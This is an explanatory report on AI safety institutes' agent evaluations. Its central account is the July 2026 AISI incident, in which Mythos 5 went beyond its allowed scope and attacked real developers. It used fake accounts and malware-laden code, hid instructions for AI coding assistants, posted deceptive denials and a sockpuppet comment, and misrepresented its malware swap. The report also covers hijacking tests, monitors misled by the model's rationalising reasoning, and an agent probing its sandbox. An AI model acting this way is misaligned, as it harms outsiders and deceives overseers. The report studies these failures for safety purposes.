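CAISI first tried 31 publicly known attacks. It used one set of scenarios to choose the best attack for each combination of model, malicious task and hiding place, then measured that attack's success on another set. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. Next, an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. That part of the test used only one malicious task and one hiding place, which is a narrow basis for ranking models.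 CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

The favourable result is some evidence that CAISI doesn't design its tests to make Chinese models look bad. But CAISI tested the American models with the safeguards that the public gets, including any filters around the model, and ran the Chinese models on its own servers without adding safeguards. This is a fair test for a business that plans to host GLM-5.2 itself. CAISI acknowledges that a customer who uses the model through Z.ai's own service might see different results.

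### The joint test of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes pooled their work more fully in July 2026 to assess Kimi K3. They published their assessment a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing its files, so they had little time to tell defenders what the model could do.

UK AISI and CAISI combined AISI's cyber range The Last Ones with ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and measures how far it gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. The most serious outcome lets the attacker run any code on the target. They report that Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

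Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once, which shows that it can break into a weakly defended network without writing the most serious browser attacks. The browser-attack result alone might have suggested that the model posed little danger, so the institutes learned more by using two different tests than they would have by running either one twice.

Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only a selection of cyber tests in the joint assessment, and they estimated its overall cyber skill from ExploitBench alone. The assessment also gives an older model, GLM-5.2, a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's report on that model two weeks earlier gives 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The difference is unexplained, so it is safer to compare models within one report where possible.

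### Nine participants and nine languages

The international network's joint exercise on agents, published in July 2025, involved Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission. The United States is not listed as a participant. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the cybersecurity part, which included analyses of different prompts and of bugs in the virtual machines.

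The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, not to rank them, so *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the full account, doesn't name the models. For the fraud and leakage part, the participants gave 156 tasks to a larger closed-weight model and a smaller open-weight one. They ran the tasks in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

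In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent but a file contained planted instructions, as in CAISI's hijacking tests. The leakage part also included ordinary requests with a hidden risk. For instance, a user might ask the agent to post several tweets from a file when one of the tweets contains a password. No attacker is involved, and a careful agent would leave the password out or ask the user first.

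The larger model passed an average of 46% of the tasks and the smaller one 23%. Not all the failures involved harm, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or couldn't use the tools. Runs that people found impossible to assess lowered the pass rate too, because the formula divides the passes by all tasks. In the English-language tests, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. A low pass rate in this exercise therefore mixes dangerous behaviour with incompetence, and a company would need to fix these in different ways.

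The exercise also tested two AI models as judges of the agents' work. People scored the same work separately, without seeing the models' verdicts in their main annotation sheets. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient. In one case, they classed a request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one as harmless. But in Mandarin Chinese both judges were stricter than the people, so testers can't correct for the problem by lowering every score.

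People also disagreed, and could not always settle questions such as whether sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name was a leak. The participants concluded that testers should agree on how to judge such cases before scoring starts.

### What the tools got wrong

The participants took some tasks from benchmarks that, like Petri, use a language model to make up tool results. They replaced the model with hand-written tools to get consistent results across languages. This removed one source of random variation, but the tools still did not behave like real ones. For instance, a simulated version of GitHub's search did not support a common search command, so agents that used the command correctly could not make progress.

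Planted instructions sometimes failed for a similar reason. When a tool returned a Twitter profile containing a malicious instruction, some agents treated the instruction as ordinary text to copy. These agents passed the test, but might not have resisted a better-written attack. A few agents also wrote that they were in a simulation, sometimes while carrying out the harmful task.

Translation could also make a tool fail, for example when a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool that had to look it up. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern in safety across languages, but the exercise could not have detected a small one, because the main test ran each model only once in each language and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

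South Korea also tested whether results varied with temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. It ran the larger model for five rounds at each of 11 temperature settings and found no significant difference in the pass rate. If this holds for other models, testers would not need to match temperature when they compare results.

Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed this with a joint test for data leaks. They gave agents 12 routine tasks, such as helping a new employee get started, in settings meant to be closer to real use. They examined, among other things, whether agents recognised sensitive data, such as passwords, and distinguished colleagues from outsiders. An agent can fail such a test without intending harm or being attacked, so this work covers a risk that neither AISI's sabotage tests nor CAISI's hijacking tests address.

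For the other participants, the 2025 exercise is better evidence of how they test agents than of how any particular agent behaves. The report withholds the models' names, so readers cannot look up a product in it as they can in AISI's or CAISI's reports. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) and the European Commission also present the exercise as an effort to find better ways to test agents. That effort is unfinished, and UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting covers open questions as well as best practice.

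### What agreement between institutes is worth

Joint work helps where it brings in knowledge that a single institute lacks. Native speakers checked the translations in all eight languages other than English, and Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks. Australia, Japan and South Korea also checked Singapore's scoring of the English transcripts, which could reveal mistakes by individual scorers.

But Singapore had run the main tests, so all the participants scored transcripts produced with the same tools. If a simulated email tool silently dropped attachments, no agent could leak a file through it, and nine institutes could agree that no file had leaked. Their agreement would be good evidence that they had read the transcripts correctly, but it would not be evidence that the agents were safe.

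Shared tests do contain such faults. CAISI found and fixed bugs in AgentDojo's standard scenarios before its 2025 study, and published the repaired version. Any institute that used the original would have had the same bugs in its tests. AISI and CAISI both use Inspect, and Astra sometimes took Inspect's default message as permission to attack. If both institutes left that message in place, they might get similar attack rates partly because they use the same software.

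Shared software does make results easier to compare, and when one institute fixes a bug, the others can benefit. But to confirm a surprising result, a second institute would do better to write its own scenarios and tools for the same question. If both institutes then found that agents leaked passwords at a similar rate, a fault in one institute's email tool could not explain both results.

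## The July 2026 test in which the internet was real

From 25 to 28 July 2026, agents in one AISI evaluation could send real email because AISI had deliberately left their internet access on. They tried to deceive real software developers, whose responses were unscripted. A fault in a simulated email tool can't distort a test in which agents send real email.

AISI was comparing one of its existing cyber ranges with a new one, using seven models with their cyber classifiers switched off. According to OpenAI, the agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. Their instructions listed the networks they were allowed to attack and named several systems they were not.

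AISI later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those 10 runs were by Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of scope in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%, but the runs affected one another. One Mythos 5 agent left its GitHub login details, with instructions for working together, where other agents working on the same challenge could find them, and later agents used what it had left. Sol also reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. Each run in a simulation starts afresh, but whatever an agent leaves on the real internet is still there for the next one, so the ten runs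 amount to fewer than ten independent observations.

The other five models did not misbehave in any run, but this is weak evidence that they are safer. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved in 10% of runs would have a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of completing nine runs without misbehaving.

### The attack on an open-source project

Most of the unsanctioned actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It searched GitHub for words related to the exercise's theme and found a small, unrelated project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent mistook two real developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in keywords and network records.

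The agent created fake accounts and offered the project a bug fix containing hidden malware. It emailed both developers under invented names and hid instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the project's pages.

When another GitHub user warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. A summary of its reasoning, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows that the agent planned to post a supporting comment from a second fake account a few minutes later, so that the comment would look independent. According to iTnews, the agent also replaced the malware with a new version while claiming to have corrected an accidental mistake.

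The maintainer refused the change, though a busier or more trusting one might have accepted it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code had opened it in an isolated environment built for handling malware, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on people being vigilant.

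At one point the agent reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", according to iTnews, but it still treated the developers as part of the exercise. Citing AISI's technical report, Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reports that Mythos 5 held back from more extensive hacking.

Sol's two actions were less serious. In one, it used the abandoned token to investigate whether a machine in the range was checking GitHub for updates, and it registered accounts with outside providers. In the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet. The setup didn't work, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

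iTnews adds that Sol got past four CAPTCHAs while it was registering the accounts. Its success is a hint that the simulated CAPTCHAs that stopped many of Astra's attacks may have been harder than some real ones, although four puzzles are far too few to settle it.

### Why AISI did not prevent it

AISI had given all the agents internet access, so none of them had to break out of anything. AISI names several other causes, starting with the agents' persistence at a very hard task. In a number of runs, AISI had also misconfigured the instructions, which led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going out of scope. But in some runs the agent had everything it needed for the intended solution and still went out of scope, so the misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

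AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed an explicit rule against deceiving people or using the internet against outsiders. The missing rule probably mattered, because one sentence about scope made Astra's attacks much rarer in the later simulations.

AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found the malicious code change and stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. If the agent hadn't used Tor, the activity might have continued until somebody read the transcripts.

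Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had put no restrictions on the agents' network access. Given that the classifiers were also off, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. AISI partly accepts this criticism. It says its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree, and that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models but did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

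However, the setup explains only why the agents could reach real people, not why one of the seven models accounted for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions. It was also not obvious that an agent given internet access to download tools would invent a second person to vouch for its malware. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior". The term fits AISI's account, in which the agent pursued its assigned goal in ways nobody wanted.

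Anthropic and OpenAI both replied that the test conditions did not represent normal use, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*. This is a fair point about Sol, which customers normally get with classifiers, but it is less convincing for Mythos 5. iTnews reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, for defensive security work, and without the classifiers built into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart. Invited customers may therefore have a model fairly close to the one AISI tested.

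### Changes to test security

AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute had finished the first phase of improvements, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing.

AISI had promised three changes before resuming the riskiest tests. Staff now have to justify giving agents internet access, which had been standard in AISI's cyber testing, and finer controls limit what the agents can reach. Purpose-built monitoring can flag or block an action during an evaluation. AISI also committed to designing its tests on the assumption that a capable model may act outside a test's scope, and to checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

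These measures address the causes AISI had named, but the controls on internet access may make the tests less realistic. A human attacker can download any tool, so an agent limited to an approved list of sites may look less capable than it is. This loss of realism is clearly worth accepting for AISI, since unrestricted access would put strangers at risk every time it measures a model's skill.

By August, AISI had also scanned about 40,000 transcripts from earlier evaluations for similar behaviour that it might have missed, according to iTnews. Such a search can only find incidents that have already happened. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, similarly warned that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough.

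The developers had to change their practices too, because they had supplied models with safeguards turned off. OpenAI promised to review how it assesses requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, and how testers and developers notify each other of incidents. Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before running its pre-release models without cyber safeguards.

In October 2026, the British government announced that AISI and other bodies would develop ways to contain incidents involving agents. Muncaster reports that ministers also planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with measures including the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Such a rule would suit the July incident, which came close to causing harm but did no known harm.

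Better security protects outsiders however a model tends to behave, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 attacked them. In August, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real. AISI (2026) argues that the answer matters beyond testing because people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks unsupervised.

### Replaying the attack with clearer facts

Järviniemi and colleagues investigated this by reconstructing the incident in simulation. AISI released their results on 23 October 2026, and the paper followed in November.

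The researchers started from the corrected summary of the worst run, taken just before the agent submitted its malicious code, and added as many as 16 clarifications. These included that the agent was on the live public internet, that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, that the maintainers were not authorised targets, and that the planned attack would not lead to the flag. For each number of clarifications below 16, the researchers averaged over different random selections so that the result would not depend on which ones they used.

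From each edited summary, they had the model continue the task for up to 50 turns in some runs, and in others asked it directly whether the attack would harm a real person, whether it was in scope, or whether the maintainer was real. They could then compare what the model did with what it said about the same situation.

Once it had about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it kept attacking in all 25 runs.

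Finally, the researchers added a section under a heading that instructed the model not to attack. In it, they repeated that the maintainers were real and told the model to undo what it had already done to them. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

Sixteen facts that should have ruled out the attack had no visible effect, but a direct order reduced the number of runs in which it occurred from 25 to 3. An operator would be unwise to assume that an agent like Mythos 5 will work out what the facts imply, or to rely on the order alone.

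Two features of the experiment make these results look somewhat worse than they are. Järviniemi and colleagues counted a run as a continued attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action, so some of the 25 runs may have involved only preparation. The edited summary also still listed the attack among the next steps, which left the model with a plan that conflicted with the facts. In ordinary work, an operator would usually put a rule about scope in the main instructions. The researchers acknowledge this last point but still find the 3 runs concerning.

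### Other models in the same position

The researchers ran the same experiment on other models, and their main comparison covers seven. Six of them (Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5) frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The researchers left out Astra because it too often suspected that it was in a simulation.

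GPT-5.5 had never attempted delivery in AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, mostly citing practical difficulty. In the July 2026 test, the summary gave it a working GitHub account and a half-finished attack, which removed much of that difficulty.

As in AISI's sabotage continuation test, the misconduct had begun before the model took over, so the experiment measures how readily a model continues someone else's attack. The exception is Mythos 5, which had started the attack itself and was continuing from its own record. Even models that didn't continue the attack usually left the agent's earlier actions against the maintainer in place. If a company replaces a misbehaving agent with a better one, it can't assume that the new agent will undo what the old one did.

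Possible harm to real people or systems came up in the chain of thought in 11% to 57% of the runs in which the model attacked, depending on the model.

### The case for motivated reasoning

AISI's explanation is that Mythos 5 engages in a form of motivated reasoning, which in people means reaching the conclusion they want and then finding arguments for it. For example, a trainee locksmith who has spent all day failing to open a practice door might start on the house across the road, then take the owner's welcome mat as evidence that she is an actor hired for the course.

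Mythos 5 gave reasons much like the welcome mat. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, it often answered that he or she was simulated. The researchers compiled 15 types of clearly invalid justification from the models' answers and counted how often each appeared. These are some of the ones Mythos 5 gave:

| Supposed sign that the maintainer was simulated | Share of answers | Why it is invalid |
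|---|---|---|
| The project had a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant | 90% | Many human developers use the assistant |
| Machines in the range had looked up common internet services | 86% | The lookups had no particular link to this maintainer |
| The maintainer's profile mentioned AI coding tools | 83% | Many real developers mention them |
| The profile or project page invited contributions | 49% | Open-source projects often do |
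| The exercise had to be solvable | 34% | This assumes that the attack was the intended solution |
| The date was 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

All the invalid justifications supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. If Mythos 5 were simply bad at weighing evidence, some of its mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers also found that it gave invalid justifications more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of general ability doesn't explain them.

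The timing of the answers is further evidence. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. As an attack went on, the model more often answered that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with the task. The tool results gave little support for these answers. Opus 5 reviewed them and found evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, no evidence either way in 6, and evidence for a link in 1.

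In another experiment, the researchers told models to investigate whether the maintainer was real and report back. Mythos 5 concluded every time that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models usually concluded the opposite. But the tools for this investigation were simulated, so it isn't clear what a careful investigator should have concluded.

The researchers think the behavior was aimed at completing the assigned task. They suggest that training may reward a model for reaching whatever conclusion lets it finish, even if the evidence doesn't support it.

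### Weak points in the explanation

The gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on which question the researchers asked. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. The gap was slight at most for Mythos 5.1, Sol and GPT-5.5. The finding that six of the seven models attacked against their own stated judgement is therefore less firm than the finding about Mythos 5, which held for both questions.

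The one-sidedness of the catalogue is also weaker evidence than it looks, because readers who know that the maintainer was real may not notice a bad argument for that conclusion. For example, few readers would object if a model said that a maintainer must be human because the profile has a photograph, even though a photograph proves nothing. The researchers did not report having anyone grade the justifications without knowing the right answer.

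A model that strongly expected a simulation could make some of the same mistakes without any motive. Capture-the-flag exercises are normally artificial, so a model that has seen many of them might assume that everyone it meets in one is invented. That would explain why the model favoured the simulation explanation at the start, but not so easily why it favoured it more as the evidence against a link grew.

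Much of the evidence also comes from the models' own answers and chains of thought, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to verify either. But the finding that Mythos 5 continued its attacks despite 16 clarifications is based on what the model did, so it would hold even if every explanation the model gave were unreliable.

AISI could not see how Anthropic had trained the model, so its suggestion about training remains a hypothesis. Anthropic examined the training, and its findings only partly support that hypothesis.

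### Anthropic's analysis and METR's review

In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in its own tests, one of which involved Mythos 5. It had originally said that its models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that this explanation accepted a model's stated beliefs too readily when its reasoning might be motivated. Anthropic has since withdrawn the explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

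Anthropic's new account closely resembles AISI's. Anthropic found "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified the model's actions, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool results from the model's incident, without the history that preceded them. The copies were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system than the model had been during the attack. This is good evidence that Mythos 5 could interpret the signs correctly and that something about being in the middle of the task made it misread them.

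Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. AISI's experiments rely partly on direct questioning, and this result makes such questioning a less reliable way to find out what a model believes.

Anthropic examined its training and found examples of biased reasoning but no single root cause. The behaviour did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence against AISI's suggestion that training directly rewards it. But Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced the behaviour, so training evidently has some influence.

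The newer Claude models attack less, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In its September analysis, Anthropic favoured better training as the explanation, while AISI's researchers say they can't separate the effect of training from that of the models' awareness of being tested.

Motivated reasoning can also mislead the monitors meant to catch it. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought after the event, and found that this monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. After the October report, Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in AISI's test immediately, according to The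 Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The live monitors' results make that plausible, but a company that only reviews its agents' reasoning afterwards shouldn't expect the same protection.

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the July incident, but they shared transcripts and discussed their findings throughout, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people interpret the incident, and AISI was investigating a failure of its own security. Both arranged for METR to look at the evidence. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it was planning a METR review. It has since signed an agreement, initially for eight weeks, covering the four incidents in its own tests.

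AISI's researchers wrote that they were giving METR the transcripts and access it needed to review the July incident independently, but their paper contains no findings from that review. METR could test the explanation directly by having people judge the models' justifications without knowing which maintainers were real.

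## Whether models know they are in a simulation

In July 2026, Mythos 5 treated a real software developer as part of a simulation. The developers in AISI's simulated tests, by contrast, are invented, and a model that works this out may act less carefully than it would with real people. It may also work out that someone is checking its conduct, which could make it act more carefully.

A model shows simulation awareness when it states or suspects that its surroundings or tool results are not real. It shows evaluation awareness when it states or suspects that it is being tested, especially for good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues explain that simulation awareness could make a test overestimate how often a model misbehaves, while evaluation awareness could make it underestimate this.

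Suppose an agent manages repairs for a landlord and could save money by forging a gas-safety certificate. If it decides that the tenants are invented, it may forge the certificate because nobody can get hurt. If it decides that testers are checking its honesty, it may refuse, even though it would have forged the certificate in a real job.

In an openly announced hacking exercise, the model already knows that testers are measuring its skill. Its behaviour could improve if it suspects that the exercise is really a test of alignment. A model can believe both in the same run, and nobody knows how much either belief affects its behaviour, so testers can't assume that the two effects cancel out.

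### Three ways to measure awareness

The simplest method is to scan what the model writes, including its chain of thought, for mentions of tests or simulations. AISI uses a language model to do this and has people check the passages it flags. A scan can only find suspicions that the model writes down. In the case study of research sabotage, AISI found no mention of testing in GPT-5's visible output, but it couldn't read the chain of thought, so the result is very weak evidence that the model didn't suspect a test.

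A model may mention that it could be in a test without believing that it is. Souly and colleagues found that models often raised this possibility, continued the task, and later reasoned confidently as though the work were real.

After a run, testers can also load the transcript, ask the model whether it came from a test, and have the model explain its answer. This can reveal suspicions the model never wrote down, but the question can also create a suspicion the model didn't have before. The wording also matters. Anthropic found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different answer from a direct question about whether the model was connected to the real internet.

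The third method is the paired comparison that AISI used to check its imitation of Claude Code. A model is given two transcripts and has to pick the one from the test. AISI randomised the order of the transcripts and used eight wordings. This method measures whether a model can find differences between tests and real use, but not whether it would notice them unprompted, because an agent at work has no second transcript for comparison.

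Some researchers instead train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise awareness in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a warning by Devbunova that such a probe may be detecting the format of the prompt. If all the test prompts in a collection are neatly laid out and all the real ones are messy, a probe could separate them perfectly without detecting any awareness.

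### Ordinary tasks and sabotage scenarios

In the April 2026 case study, the pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5 told simulated transcripts from real ones with 62% accuracy on ordinary coding tasks, and most of the other models did worse than chance. When AISI asked the models about one transcript at a time, they labelled simulated and real transcripts as tests at similar rates.

The models still recognised the sabotage scenarios by their high stakes, so Souly and colleagues distinguish awareness caused by the environment from awareness caused by the task. An implausible tool result is an example of the first kind. A better simulation can't remove the second.

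The researchers argue that this may matter less than it seems. If an AI company gave its model the same task in real work, the model would probably suspect a test there too, so its behaviour in the simulation would still be a reasonable guide. This argument is good where companies do assign such tasks, but weaker for dangerous situations that rarely or never occur outside tests, which are often the ones testers most want to know about.

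AISI also counted how often models mentioned testing without any prompt, averaged over the branches of each run:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 snapshot | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

The Opus 4.5 snapshot mentioned testing about half as often as Sonnet 4.5, but when asked, it was slightly better at telling the sabotage scenarios from real work. Fewer mentions of testing therefore don't prove that a newer model is more likely to mistake the tests for real work.

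Models' awareness of being evaluated has already limited what evaluators will conclude. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* notes that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being evaluated too often for the results to be reliable. UK AISI published its later sabotage results but cited increasing evaluation awareness as a reason to interpret them cautiously.

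### What an agent can learn inside a sandbox

An agent running on a real machine gets real tool results, but it can still find clues that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The institute ran OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there. At first the agent could reach the outside network only through internal proxies, which it needed to access the language models it ran on.

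The clues were mostly ordinary technical details. Network settings and security certificates contained AISI's domain name. The agent inferred an employee's full name from a username in the settings of its container, the isolated space in which it ran. Hardware identifiers showed which cloud provider the institute used. One request to an internal service returned the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had fine-tuned, from which the agent worked out an accurate timeline of the institute's research.

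AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to get the same information. When staff added a proxy to hide the institute's internal addresses, the agent connected directly to the services instead and read AISI's name in their certificates.

OpenClaw also concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, partly from information about AISI's work. Publishing more about an institute's tests may make this inference easier for models trained on those publications. Removing every identifying detail from the simulation may not help, because a real company's network is full of old files and half-finished projects, so a nearly empty one also suggests a test.

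The experiment measured what an agent can discover when asked to look, so it doesn't show how often agents discover the same things during other tasks. But reading certificates and network settings is part of a hacking exercise, so an agent doing one may well find the same clues without trying to find out whether it is being tested.

### What the models wrote in the cybersecurity simulations

In the November 2026 results for eight models, Järviniemi and colleagues distinguished between raising the possibility of a simulation and accepting it as a working assumption. Most of the models considered, in more than half of their runs, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. All except Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated, and the same run often contained both statements.

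These statements are hard to interpret because real hacking exercises often include imitation services. A statement that GitHub is a copy may only be a sensible guess about the exercise. The statement that the tool results are fabricated is closer to the truth, since a language model wrote all of them in this test. It appeared in 89% of Astra's runs, 24% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and less than 10% of each other model's.

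Astra sometimes got the details right too. For instance, it found a programming error in a simulated CAPTCHA, where the code compared two values that could never be equal. Souly and colleagues think this kind of awareness may partly explain why Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models, but say they can't confidently attribute the increase to it.

Evaluation awareness followed a different pattern. Mythos 5, which attempted an attack in 60% of runs, wrote that it suspected an alignment test in only 2%. When AISI asked afterwards what the exercise was for, the model named alignment as at least part of the purpose in 45% of its answers. It may have recognised the test more often than it wrote, or the question itself may have suggested the idea.

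AISI had the full chain of thought to analyse for only 100 runs of Mythos 5, so the 2% is probably two runs. The figure is low even allowing for chance. The newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often.

### Why the newer Claude models are hard to judge

Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 may have had very low attack rates because they are better aligned or because they recognized that they were in an alignment test. Either would produce the same result, so comparing the models' attack rates can't show which explanation is right.

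AISI's reading of transcripts gives some support to the second explanation. In the reconstruction of the July incident, Opus 5.5 wrote more often that it might be in an alignment test, and this suspicion generally led models not to attack.

The newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, attacked so rarely overall that they must have behaved well in nearly all the runs in which they wrote nothing about an alignment test. This would be strong evidence of better alignment if models always wrote down their suspicions, but the gap between 2% and 45% for Mythos 5 is a reason to doubt that they do.

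The association could also have another cause. A model that reads its instructions more carefully might notice both that an attack is out of scope and that the exercise looks like a test of whether it will stay in scope. Careful reading would then explain both its suspicion and its good behaviour.

Anthropic's own tests are less reassuring about the newer models. Anthropic recreated in simulation the incident in which Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

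The same two models had attempted delivery in 1% or fewer of AISI's runs. Anthropic's harmful actions and AISI's final stage aren't the same measure, but the difference between 30% and 1% is too large to ignore. One possible explanation is that the models saw AISI's exercise as a test of their conduct and Anthropic's replica as a world with nobody in it, but the scenarios also differ in many other ways.

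To find out whether suspicion is responsible, researchers would have to change a single model's suspicion and keep the rest of the test the same. Järviniemi and colleagues compared the suspicions of different models in their 100 scenarios, but did not change any model's suspicion.

### Experiments that change what a model suspects

Anthropic ran experiments of this kind on simulation awareness, using records of its own incidents. For Mythos 5, the researchers took the record of the PyPI incident up to just before the model committed to uploading the malicious code. They edited the earlier tool results, for example by adding details of genuine or fake security certificates, and had the model continue from that point.

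Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs with signs of a real system and about 11% of runs without them. The researchers then tried a single line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet.

They also tested an internal research model of roughly the same ability. During its incident, this model had broken into strangers' systems and stopped after recognising a real company's name. The researchers restarted it from that point and let it take up to ten more actions. In some runs, they wrote the beginning of its next piece of reasoning.

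| Model | What the researchers changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs of a real system | Acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs, much as before |
| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the machine was on the public internet | Never uploaded the code by its original route |
| Internal model | Nothing | Stopped the attack in 5.5% of runs |
| Internal model | Began its reasoning with a neutral statement | Stopped in 14% |
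| Internal model | Began its reasoning by stating that the situation was real | Stopped in 100% |
| Internal model | Began its reasoning by stating that the internet was simulated | Stopped in 0% |

Whether the internal model wrote that the situation was real clearly affected whether it attacked. For Mythos 5, even a large change in what it wrote made little difference unless the evidence was unambiguous. After the outright statement, Mythos 5 still looked for a simulated way to upload the code in 22% of runs.

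This seems to conflict with AISI's reconstruction of the July incident, in which Mythos 5 went on attacking despite 16 clarifications. The position of the information may partly explain the difference, since AISI put the clarifications in a long summary and Anthropic put its line in the latest tool result. In a related experiment, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

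These experiments are limited because words that researchers put into a model's reasoning may affect the model more than a suspicion it forms by itself. Another limit is that the model continues from a history of misconduct, as in AISI's reconstruction.

Other researchers have tried to change evaluation awareness directly, often through activation steering, which adds or removes a pattern in a model's internal activity while it runs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites 2025 work by Hua and colleagues, who found that steering could weaken behaviour linked to evaluation awareness and make a model act more as it would in deployment.

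*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering the open-weight model Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B towards awareness of evaluation lowered its self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%. Words suggesting awareness appeared in 5.2% of its reasoning records, up from 0.8%. The lower score is what one would expect if a model behaves better when it suspects a test.

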